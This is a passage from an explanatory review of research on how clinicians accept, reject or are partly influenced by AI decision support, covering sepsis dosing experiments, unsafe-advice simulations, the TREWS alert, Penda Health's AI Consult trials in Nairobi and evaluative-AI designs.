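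These ratings are hard to interpret because every clinician saw the displays in the same order, which Sivaraman and colleagues chose so that participants could get used to the interface gradually. By the third patient, the clinicians were more familiar with the AI and perhaps more tired, and either could have changed their ratings. The researchers did shuffle the patients, so one difficult case can't account for the pattern.

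Clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. But they matched it 33% of the time when they saw no recommendation, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway.

The researchers picked moments when the model departed from what past clinicians had most often done. This tests how people respond to a challenge, but it probably produces more rejections than everyday use would. Participants chose only a direction for each treatment, however, so some of the advice was less unusual than this selection suggests. For two of the four patients, most of the attending physicians who saw no AI made the choice the AI recommended. About 30 of the 72 decisions made with AI matched its recommendation. Only six of those differed from the attending majority, so the other 24 or so must have concerned the two patients for whom the advice was conventional.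 Clinicians fully followed the unusual advice, given for the other two patients, in roughly one decision in six.

A log of recommendations and final decisions would have recorded about 30 acceptances and 42 rejections. The recordings suggest that the AI fully changed 12 decisions, partly influenced 15 and had no apparent effect on 45. Many of the logged acceptances would therefore be decisions that only happened to match the AI's recommendation, and many of the rejections would be decisions it partly influenced. The recordings can also miss influences, since people don't always notice or mention them.

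The AI may also have moved clinicians towards options that neither it nor the attending majority favoured. Clinicians matched the attending majority 63% of the time without AI and 50% with it, and most of the decisions that departed from the majority did not match the AI either. The difference was not statistically significant, and order could explain it, because clinicians always saw the patient without AI first. If the effect is real, it could be good or bad for patients, and we could not detect it by measuring only how often clinicians agree with the AI.

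### Dangerous advice

Because sepsis has no agreed right dose, the study could not show how well clinicians catch bad advice. Researchers at Imperial College London avoided this problem by making some of the advice obviously dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), 38 intensive care physicians each saw six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter who played the nurse. For each patient, they set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation and then set the doses again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and gave each physician four safe ones and two that involved extreme over- or underdosing.

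The physicians stopped a little over 80% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior or second opinion are counted too, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92%. Junior physicians asked for such an opinion far more often than senior physicians (65% against 25%), so the result depends partly on having a colleague available to ask.

The 29% rejection rate for safe recommendations matters because a usable tool would rarely give unsafe advice, so most of the recommendations clinicians rejected would be safe. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and clinicians behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 41 of the unsafe recommendations and let nine through, but they would also stop about 276 safe ones. Whether that does any harm depends on whether the clinicians' own doses are as good, which a rejection rate doesn't measure.

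A recommendation that a physician stops can still change the dose she prescribes. After unsafe advice, the physicians' own vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. In one case with a marked shift, the shift was not apparent among the physicians who hadn't asked for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of the altered doses.

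*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly describes the same experiment. The team, the six sepsis cases and the role of the nurse all match, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe (an average of 960 fixations, against 700 when it was safe). They did not look significantly more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

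To test social pressure, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about one of the two unsafe recommendations. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the recommendation but let it go ahead.

This is fairly reassuring about gross errors. But the physicians had already set their own dose, they knew nobody had tested the tool on current patients, and the researchers asked them outright whether to stop it. A plausible but wrong diagnosis from a chatbot is harder to catch.

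The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) addresses errors of that kind. Automation bias, a form of overreliance, is the uncritical acceptance of automated output. Physicians with AI training saw advice from a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and could choose whether to use it. The advice contained errors for only one of the two groups. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and specifies that assessors grade the answers without knowing which advice each physician saw.

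The grades show how the advice affected the diagnosis, but the comparison can't isolate overreliance. A physician who would miss a diagnosis alone might get it right with correct advice and still miss it after wrong advice. She would score lower in the group that saw errors, even though the wrong advice did her no harm. A gap between the groups therefore combines the mistakes that bad advice causes with those that good advice would have prevented. A third group without AI would separate the two. Because all the physicians had AI training, the trial also can't show how much that training protects them.

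### When clinicians follow only the cautious advice

Clinicians may also respond to advice differently depending on what is recommended. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, by the research network CAMO-Net, summarises the network's study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In the study, 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals read written cases and decided, with and without an AI's advice, whether patients could move from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Most decisions were similar either way, and the clinicians could recognise and ignore incorrect recommendations. However, they were significantly more likely to follow the AI's advice when it was against switching. They opened the explanations in only 9% of the cases where these were available.

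CAMO-Net takes the rejection of wrong advice as evidence against overreliance. The preference for cautious advice is less reassuring. Hospitals already switch patients to tablets less often than they could, and the researchers hope such a tool will reduce unnecessary intravenous treatment. If clinicians accept advice to wait and discount advice to switch, even an accurate tool could leave patients on a drip longer. The overall acceptance rate might still look normal because it combines both kinds of advice. The study used written cases, so it can't show whether this happens on a ward.

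### Influence that a rejection hides

Doctors can move a radiation dose part of the way towards an AI's recommendation, so dose changes measure its influence more finely than acceptance or rejection does. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked cancer doctors to adjust the dose midway through a course of radiotherapy, first alone and then with advice from a reinforcement-learning model. Nine doctors assessed eight lung cancer patients, and eight doctors assessed nine liver cancer patients, giving 72 pairs of decisions for each disease.

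After the advice, the doctors changed 41 of the lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the liver decisions (47%), mostly in the direction of the advice. Most of the statistical tests on individual doctors and patients found no significant difference between the doses before and after the advice. But each test covered only eight or nine decisions, and increases could cancel out reductions, so a real influence was easy to miss.

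Across all the decisions, the doctors tended to agree more with recommendations they trusted more, but trust was a poor guide to what some individuals did. One doctor gave the AI the highest possible trust rating for every lung patient and never changed a dose. Another also changed nothing for the lung patients, pointing to trials in which higher doses had brought no benefit, but cut one liver patient's dose from 7 gray (a unit of radiation) per session to 4, close to the AI's 4.2.

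The screen also showed the predicted chances of tumour control and of complications for every possible dose. Some doctors used these predictions to choose their own dose instead of following the recommendation. That would count as a rejection, although the AI had informed the decision. If a doctor's first dose matched the AI's and they kept it, nobody can tell from the doses whether the advice mattered.

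It is also unclear whether the changes helped. With no right answer available, Niraula and colleagues scored each dose as

score = *P*(tumour control) × (1 − *P*(complication))

where 1 is a perfect result. Among the decisions that doctors changed, the average score rose by 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer. Niraula and colleagues see an overall improvement, but these gains are tiny, and both probabilities came from the AI system whose advice they were evaluating. The doctors also agreed with one another somewhat more after seeing the advice, which is an improvement only if they converged on better doses.

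An AI's advice can affect the work clinicians do before a decision even when it doesn't change the decision. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 21 interview and observation studies, including the one by Sivaraman and colleagues. In six of them, clinicians who disagreed with the AI then consulted a colleague, ordered tests, examined the patient, reread the record or monitored the patient more closely. Parsons and colleagues dispute the assumption in World Health Organization guidance that an AI adds little value when clinicians disregard its results. However, they worked from other researchers' published quotations and could not estimate how often such reassessment happens.

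Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis experiment likewise said they would next gather more information at the bedside. One said that if they disagreed with the AI, they would walk into the room, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and do an ultrasound scan. The experiment offered only changes to fluids and vasopressors, so it couldn't record these steps.

Such reassessment can help or harm the patient, though the log would show a rejection either way. If the breathless man's physician rejects a suggestion of pulmonary embolism but goes back to examine his legs, she may notice the swollen calf and change her mind. If she rejects the same suggestion for a patient without a clot but orders a CT scan to be safe, he gets unnecessary radiation and a delay.

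### Are trust and reliance the wrong things to measure?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, generalize from such cases to criticize how researchers evaluate clinical AI, including in some of their own earlier studies. They group trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task under the acronym TRAP. Researchers who use these measures assume that the clinician and the AI do the same task and that the clinician ends by accepting or rejecting an answer.

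The negotiators show one way this assumption fails. Timing is another problem. Advice that seems useful in an experiment may be unnecessary on a ward if it appears after the clinician has entered the order. The AI's task may also be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis counts against the AI in an experiment, but in practice it might lead to a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Clinicians also find uses the designers didn't plan, such as showing an explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues want experiments to include more of the surrounding work. For example, radiologists could write their diagnoses in free text, as they would for a real patient, so that researchers can study more than how many AI diagnoses the radiologists accept.

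This argument could excuse almost any tool, because it counts prompting reflection or discussion as value, and nearly every AI does that. Wrong advice might lead to a useful test or to a wrong treatment, and researchers who stop checking answers against the truth can't tell which is more common. Several of the problems with reliance also come from crude measurement. Reliance is a much more informative measure if researchers record what the clinician would have decided alone, allow for partial changes, and compare both that decision and the final one with the right answer. *Over-Relying on Reliance* accepts part of this, since it calls for more realistic measures of trust and reliance and not for abandoning them.

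The objection is convincing for diagnosis, where a later test or biopsy often shows whether the diagnosis was right. It has less force for sepsis doses, because there is no right answer to show whether a clinician should have relied on the AI. Researchers would have to compare outcomes for patients whose clinicians have the tool with outcomes for patients whose clinicians don't. Several participants in the sepsis experiment said they would want evidence of better outcomes before they trusted the AI. But if clinicians in such a trial mostly ignore the advice, as those in the experiment did in 45 of the 72 decisions, researchers will learn little about whether the advice is any good.

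## The case for better recommendations

Clinicians who reject a recommendation may be right to do so. The German physicians mostly turned down a default antibiotic they did not need help choosing, and the physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped most of the dangerous doses. If such reactions are typical, developers should keep giving clinicians recommendations but make them accurate, timely and easy to use.

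This argument depends on four claims. Clinicians reject advice mainly because it is wrong, late or useless. When the advice improves, they follow it more often, and they follow good advice more often than bad. Their decisions then improve, and their patients do better as a result.

The example of 100 patients shows how much a repair has to achieve. The clinician and the AI disagree on 25 cases, of which the AI is right on 15. If she follows it on a share *r* of the cases where it is right and a share *w* of those where it is wrong, then

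team score = 80 + 15*r* − 10*w*

Suppose she follows half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, so the team scores 82.5. A redesign that makes all the advice more persuasive might raise both shares to 0.7. The team would then score 83.5, still below the AI's 85. A redesign that raised *r* to 0.7 but left *w* at 0.5 would bring the score to 85.5.

### Precision, confidence and presentation

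In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, of what changes clinicians' use of AI advice. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that tested its effect, so the most obvious improvement is for the AI to make fewer mistakes.

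Developers of alerts usually aim for higher precision, the share of alerts that are correct. A better model or a higher threshold can raise precision, but a higher threshold also misses more patients. The sepsis alert in the earlier example fired for 4 of the 5 patients developing sepsis and for 9.5 others, a precision of 30%. If a higher threshold reduced this to 3 patients developing sepsis and 3 others, precision would rise to 50%, but the alert would miss two patients with sepsis instead of one.

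Another fix is to show the clinician how confident the AI is. If that confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, the AI is right on about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80%, it should help her decide when to defer. Suppose the AI is confident on 15 of the 25 disagreements and right on 12 of those, and unsure on the other 10 and right on 3. If she defers only when the AI is confident, she gets 19 of the 25 right and the team scores 89.

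Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An AI that reported 85% confidence for every patient would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 85 of the 100, but the number would not help her tell one case from another. It would also be too high when she and the AI disagree, which is when she needs it, because the AI is right in only 60% of those cases.

Only two studies in the review tested displays of certainty. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses, but clinicians did worse when the AI reported high certainty, possibly because they relied on the AI too much. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

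Ranked options should keep the second and third possibilities in view, which some clinicians asked for in interviews. The closest evidence in the review is a study of wording, in which clinicians agreed more with an AI that told them what to do than with one that described the situation neutrally. Replacing an instruction with a list may therefore lower both *r* and *w*, protecting some patients from wrong advice but keeping others from benefiting from right advice.

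Software can also show its advice only when it conflicts with the clinician's plan. In the example, she would then see advice for 25 patients instead of 100. But 10 of those 25 recommendations would be wrong, so an AI that is right on 85% of patients would seem to her to be right only 60% of the time. She would also get no warning about the 5 patients that she and the AI both get wrong, and she might take the lack of an alert as confirmation.

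This design requires the clinician to decide before she sees the AI's recommendation. Only one study in the review compared showing the recommendation before and after clinicians made their own assessment, and it found that they did better when they saw the recommendation first. One study can't settle the matter, but it is evidence that delaying the advice isn't always better.

### Explanations persuade in both directions

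An explanation should let the clinician accept advice that has good reasons behind it and reject advice that doesn't, which would raise *r* and lower *w*. But of the 13 studies in the review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Explanations raised trust and related attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and made no difference in three.

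When the AI was wrong, explanations helped in two studies by reducing clinicians' trust, but in three others clinicians accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. Two of those three were also among the five studies in which explanations improved performance overall. Explanations could have both effects if they mainly persuade clinicians to follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Performance then improves on average when most of the advice is right, but patients for whom the AI is wrong are worse off.

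A wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. "Chest pain, fast pulse, high D-dimer" would explain a prediction of pulmonary embolism equally well whether the breathless man had a clot or an infection.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians trust the AI only where trust is warranted. As groups, clinicians already do this to some extent. In four of five studies, experts, who usually have less to gain from AI, trusted it less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. But individual clinicians often could not tell right advice from wrong. In two studies, clinicians also accepted advice more readily when told that it came from a human, so they were not judging it on quality alone.

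Twenty-nine of the 45 studies used images or video, and only two took place in real clinics. The studies can show how a display changes a judgment, but hardly any could show whether patients benefit.

### TREWS and the problem of prompt responses

For sepsis, the best-known evidence of benefit comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to detect sepsis and help staff manage its treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one hospital that adopted it. TREWS was meant to give better recommendations than the hospital's previous alert, which used fixed rules and popped up whenever a patient had two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ dysfunction.

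In 2022, Adams and colleagues published their study of TREWS in five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, 6,877 patients met the sepsis criteria. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond early or late. This matters because alerts may wait longer when, for example, the care team is small or overwhelmed, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect. On calm shifts, 10% of 1,000 patients die, and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. On overwhelmed shifts, 20% of 1,000 patients die, and staff confirm 40% of alerts promptly.

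| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 800 calm + 400 overwhelmed | 80 + 80 | 13.3% |
| Late or no confirmation | 200 calm + 600 overwhelmed | 20 + 120 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation would appear to lower mortality by 4.2 points even though it saved no one. Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many such factors as possible. But researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, and a hospital record may not show how overstretched the staff were or how obvious a case looked at the bedside. Bias could also make a prompt response look less useful than it is, if staff hurry to the sickest patients.

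All the patients in this comparison had an alert, so even if prompt confirmation does save lives, the result would show that answering a TREWS alert is better than leaving it unanswered, but not how many patients would have died without TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, nevertheless describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality. It credits much of the system's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. That is plausible, but the commentary compares TREWS with the weaker Epic sepsis model and acknowledges that the two systems differ in several other ways.

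A better test is to assign the alert itself at random. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial that did this with a different alert at one centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This supports the claim that good alerts change what clinicians do. Only three of the 11 studies in the review had measured any real-world effects of an alert on care.

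### A second reader in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested several of the repairs at once. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who treat almost every kind of illness after three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the officers' work as they write it down.

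When an officer finishes part of the record and moves on, the record system sends everything written so far to the model. The checks follow the order of a visit: the complaint and vital signs, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis, and the treatment. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines, Penda's protocols and examples of each level of warning. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

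A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but may leave the plan unchanged. If the officer edits the entry, the model checks it again.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In the first version, officers had to request advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The developers then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The developers also found that the model gave too many red warnings about incomplete histories, so they relaxed that threshold but kept the red warning for missing vital signs.

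Penda then gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the researchers compared nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The table shows the relative reduction in errors among officers who had the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Errors in | First month | Main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
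|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

These are substantial gains, but by these figures about half of the visits with the tool still contained a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it. The panel could judge only the written record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may be due to officers writing down more of the questions they asked. When two physicians rated the same visit, they also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

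Patients did not report a clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### What changed with coaching

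In the first month, many officers seem to have clicked past the red warnings or not seen them. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. It also tracked this for officers without the tool, whose notes the software checked without showing them the results. At the start, the share was 35–40% in both groups.

Managers then began coaching the officers who had the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and officers learned to write their notes during the visit, while they could still act on a warning. Each officer also received a personal score and ranking. The share of visits left red fell to 20% in this group and stayed at about 40% in the group without the tool. As the table shows, the reductions in history, diagnosis and treatment errors all grew.

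The improvement can't be attributed to coaching alone. During the first month, engineers also fixed a fault that had slowed the warnings, and the developers revised the model's instructions. Officers in the main period therefore had both coaching and a better tool. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

Penda's score is a form of concordance, so it could have rewarded officers simply for obeying the AI. Korom and colleagues checked whether the colours matched the physicians' ratings. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended red for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green, so it was reasonable to press officers to take these warnings seriously. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, and tests were the only category in which the benefit did not grow.

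Officers with the tool also began to receive fewer red warnings on their first checks. The share of visits with a red first check in any category fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the officers were learning. The drop doesn't rule out the loss of skill that worried other clinicians, because nobody tested how these officers worked once they no longer had the tool.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

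Four days after that study ended, a team that included Korom and Kiptinness began a trial of AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics, with better patient follow-up. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results in June 2026 in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

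Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted odds can be lower even though the raw failure rate was higher because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group had 401.

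The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Some officers in the control group had probably used the tool in the earlier study. If they kept the habits they had learned, the difference between the groups would shrink.

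The officers' written decisions did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The trial found no significant improvement in antibiotic or malaria prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The trial therefore supports the claim that good advice improves decisions, at least as experts judge them on paper, but leaves the claim about patients unproven.

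The trial also provides unusually direct evidence on why clinicians reject advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. So in at least 723 cases, they did not fully follow advice that the panel considered appropriate. The panel judged 716 of the officers' responses to be unjustified.

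This is hard to reconcile with the view that clinicians mainly reject bad recommendations. The officers may sometimes have known something the panel didn't. In the earlier study, one complained that red warnings about injections appeared even after the officer had noted that the patient was vomiting everything. But such knowledge is unlikely to explain hundreds of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Its results suggest that even when advice is accurate and timely, clinics still need people who persuade their colleagues to consider it.

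### Does AI Consult count as a recommendation?

Supporters of process-oriented support can object that AI Consult is partly an example of their own approach. The officer reasons forward and writes a draft before the model comments on it. Three of the five checks come before the diagnosis, and the largest reduction in errors was in history-taking. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and says she would have missed the sign on any other day. She needed help with the examination, before there was a diagnosis to accept.

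The objection is largely correct, so AI Consult is not evidence that a finished answer is the best form of support. But the later checks propose changes to the diagnosis and treatment, and OpenAI describes the tool as providing recommendations at key points in a visit. At every stage, the officer accepts or rejects a suggested action. Precision, timing and presentation therefore matter as much for advice about an unfinished history as for advice about a drug. Penda's developers spent most of their effort on these three qualities.

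Neither study shows which checks produced the benefit. The drop in diagnostic errors could have come from the warnings about diagnosis or from the better histories taken beforehand. Penda could find out by giving some officers only the early checks and others only the checks on diagnosis and treatment.

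## The case for supporting the steps before the decision

Researchers who favour process-oriented support would expect Penda's early checks to matter more than its later ones. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) draw on their own experiments to argue for this kind of support in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*. They see complex decisions as processes, so a tool that supplies only the final answer leaves the user to work backward to check it. In their view, this takes effort, and when the decision is hard, people often can't do it and follow the AI whether or not it is right. If the AI helps with the earlier steps instead, the expert does the reasoning herself and brings her own knowledge to it.

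### Decisions that unfold over time

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements are the same at one moment. A model given only those measurements will make the same prediction for both, although one is ready for discharge and the other will soon need critical care. But a model that also used earlier measurements could distinguish them and still give the clinician a finished answer. The example therefore supports better models as much as a different kind of help.

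Psychology provides better evidence that decisions are processes. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something surprising, guesses at possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and tentatively settles on the one that fits best. Miller also cites studies by Klein and colleagues, who found that experienced decision-makers use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then examine those one at a time. The good ones look for evidence against an option as well as for it.

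In one study of gastroenterology diagnosis that Miller cites, intuition did significantly better than working through hypotheses, so a tool that made experts reason step by step could make their diagnoses worse. Miller responds that experts should use intuition to generate the options and the tool to help test them. The premise therefore applies mainly when the physician is seriously considering more than one explanation.

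### Checking an answer backward

Miller argues that once a diagnosis is on the screen, the physician still has to work out what is causing the patient's symptoms, and also why the software produced its answer. Most explanations of AI output help only with the second task.

A finished recommendation makes it easy for clinicians to reason backward from it, but they do not always do so. In the earlier sepsis experiment, many had a plan before they read the advice, and the one timing study in Jackson and colleagues' review favoured showing the recommendation first.

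### Reliance when the decision is hard

In two experiments by Zhang and Reicherts, which used different methods and tasks, people mostly relied on recommendations appropriately in easy decisions but became much more overreliant in hard ones. In a third, overreliance grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI only in short sessions spread over a longer period. Their explanation is that a finished answer does little to improve the understanding of someone who is already unsure. Checking recommendations can also be more work than people will accept. Airline pilots told the researchers they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation.

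But a clinician who can't tell good advice from bad does best to follow the more accurate AI every time, as in the example of 100 patients. Help with earlier steps improves on always following the AI only if it makes her better at telling good advice from bad, and evidence she can't interpret won't do that.

Making people think harder also has drawbacks. Miller describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to force people to think, such as having them answer before seeing the recommendation. These designs slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and people liked them least.

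### Evidence for and against the user's own ideas

Miller proposes a different arrangement called evaluative AI, which he introduces by describing two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. Doctors with a full waiting room may answer differently because they have less time to think.

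An evaluative tool shows the user evidence for and against each option she considers, including the trade-offs between options, without recommending one. It may also help her narrow the options to a manageable number. The physician treating the breathless man might select pulmonary embolism and see which findings count for and against it, then do the same for pneumonia and heart failure. If the evidence goes against the diagnosis she favours, she has a reason to look at the others.

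Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that a person must answer for and that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Emergency departments make many high-stakes decisions but have little time, so they meet only some of Miller's conditions.

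Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on the evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a finding *x*,

weight of evidence = log [ *P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not-*h*) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 20% of patients like the breathless man have a clot, and that he also has a fever. With invented percentages and natural logarithms, the tool might show this:

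| Finding | Patients with a clot who have it | Patients without a clot who have it | Weight for a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High D-dimer | 95% | 50% | +0.64 |
| Swollen calf | 40% | 10% | +1.39 |
| Fever | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |

The weights add up to 0.93. Adding them to the starting log odds of −1.39 gives −0.46, a probability of 39%. The sum is valid only if the findings are independent of one another, both among patients with a clot and among those without. Otherwise, some of the evidence counts twice. The model that Le and colleagues used assumes this independence.

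The physician can also discount a finding she knows is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion. The hair might have a large weight in the model even though it should not affect the diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the same method to pictures of skin lesions and shows the evidence for and against each possible skin cancer diagnosis.

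Le and colleagues tested the approach on members of the public, who judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high from six of its features. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights for that prediction. A second saw the same weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three price levels, also without the prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions. It relied on wrong predictions less than the first group did, but it also missed the benefit of correct ones slightly more often.

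The third group's gain could come from its fuller evidence, so it does not show that hiding the recommendation helps. That group had evidence about every price level, while the first had evidence about only one. The second group did worse than the third even though neither saw a prediction, which suggests that the fuller evidence matters. A fourth group with all the evidence and the prediction would have shown whether leaving out the recommendation helps.

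People's written reasons cast some doubt on the claim that this kind of help keeps them using their own knowledge. Those who saw evidence for every price level relied on it more than on what they already knew about houses. That may be sensible for amateurs, but physicians who did the same could neglect what they see at the bedside.

### A search aid and a slide for a meeting

Some clinical designs help with a step without asking the user to work through hypotheses on a screen. Zhang and Reicherts cite a tool by Lindvall and colleagues for pathologists, who have to find small structures in huge images. The tool supports data gathering by helping with this search, and leaves the pathologist to judge what she finds. If the software points to a harmless spot, she loses a little time, but if it misses a dangerous one, she may never look there. She may also lose practice in searching, as the Polish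 endoscopists perhaps did. Zhang and colleagues' redesigned sepsis alert also supports data gathering, by suggesting laboratory tests.

*Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes a tool for a step much nearer the final decision, which is whether to implant a heart pump in a patient with severe heart failure. The pump keeps some patients alive, but many do not survive long with it. Earlier fieldwork had found that clinicians considered most of these cases routine, wanted no help from a computer and rarely made decisions in front of one, except at the weekly meeting where the whole team discussed patients. The researchers designed software that prepares the meeting's slides from the medical record and puts a small chart of predicted survival after the implant in the top corner. They hoped that clinicians would ignore the chart when it matched their view and slow down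 when it did not. The team still has to decide whether to implant the pump, because the chart shows only what may happen afterwards.

Yang and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians at three US hospitals and showed the design at meetings in two of them. Nobody objected to having a prediction on the slide. Nurse practitioners and other staff below the senior doctors thought the slides could help them raise doubts they were reluctant to voice. One hospital had already shown predictions at its meetings for a year, but stopped after two journal articles reported that the model was badly calibrated. Staff there had also resented typing in the data.

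The hospitals would not let the researchers use current patients, so the slides described invented ones. A long silence followed each presentation, and clinicians said they could not judge a patient they had never met. The study therefore couldn't show whether the chart slows a team down at the right moment. It did show that people can read the same forecast very differently, since some took the predicted survival to mean that an implant was futile and others took it to mean that the patient needed one immediately. Leaving the decision to clinicians preserves their judgment but doesn't resolve their disagreements about what the evidence means.

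### Eight cues for treating sepsis

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how pieces of information affect a decision. It treats an AI display as a collection of cues, each of which can influence a clinician's thinking whether or not the display includes a recommendation.

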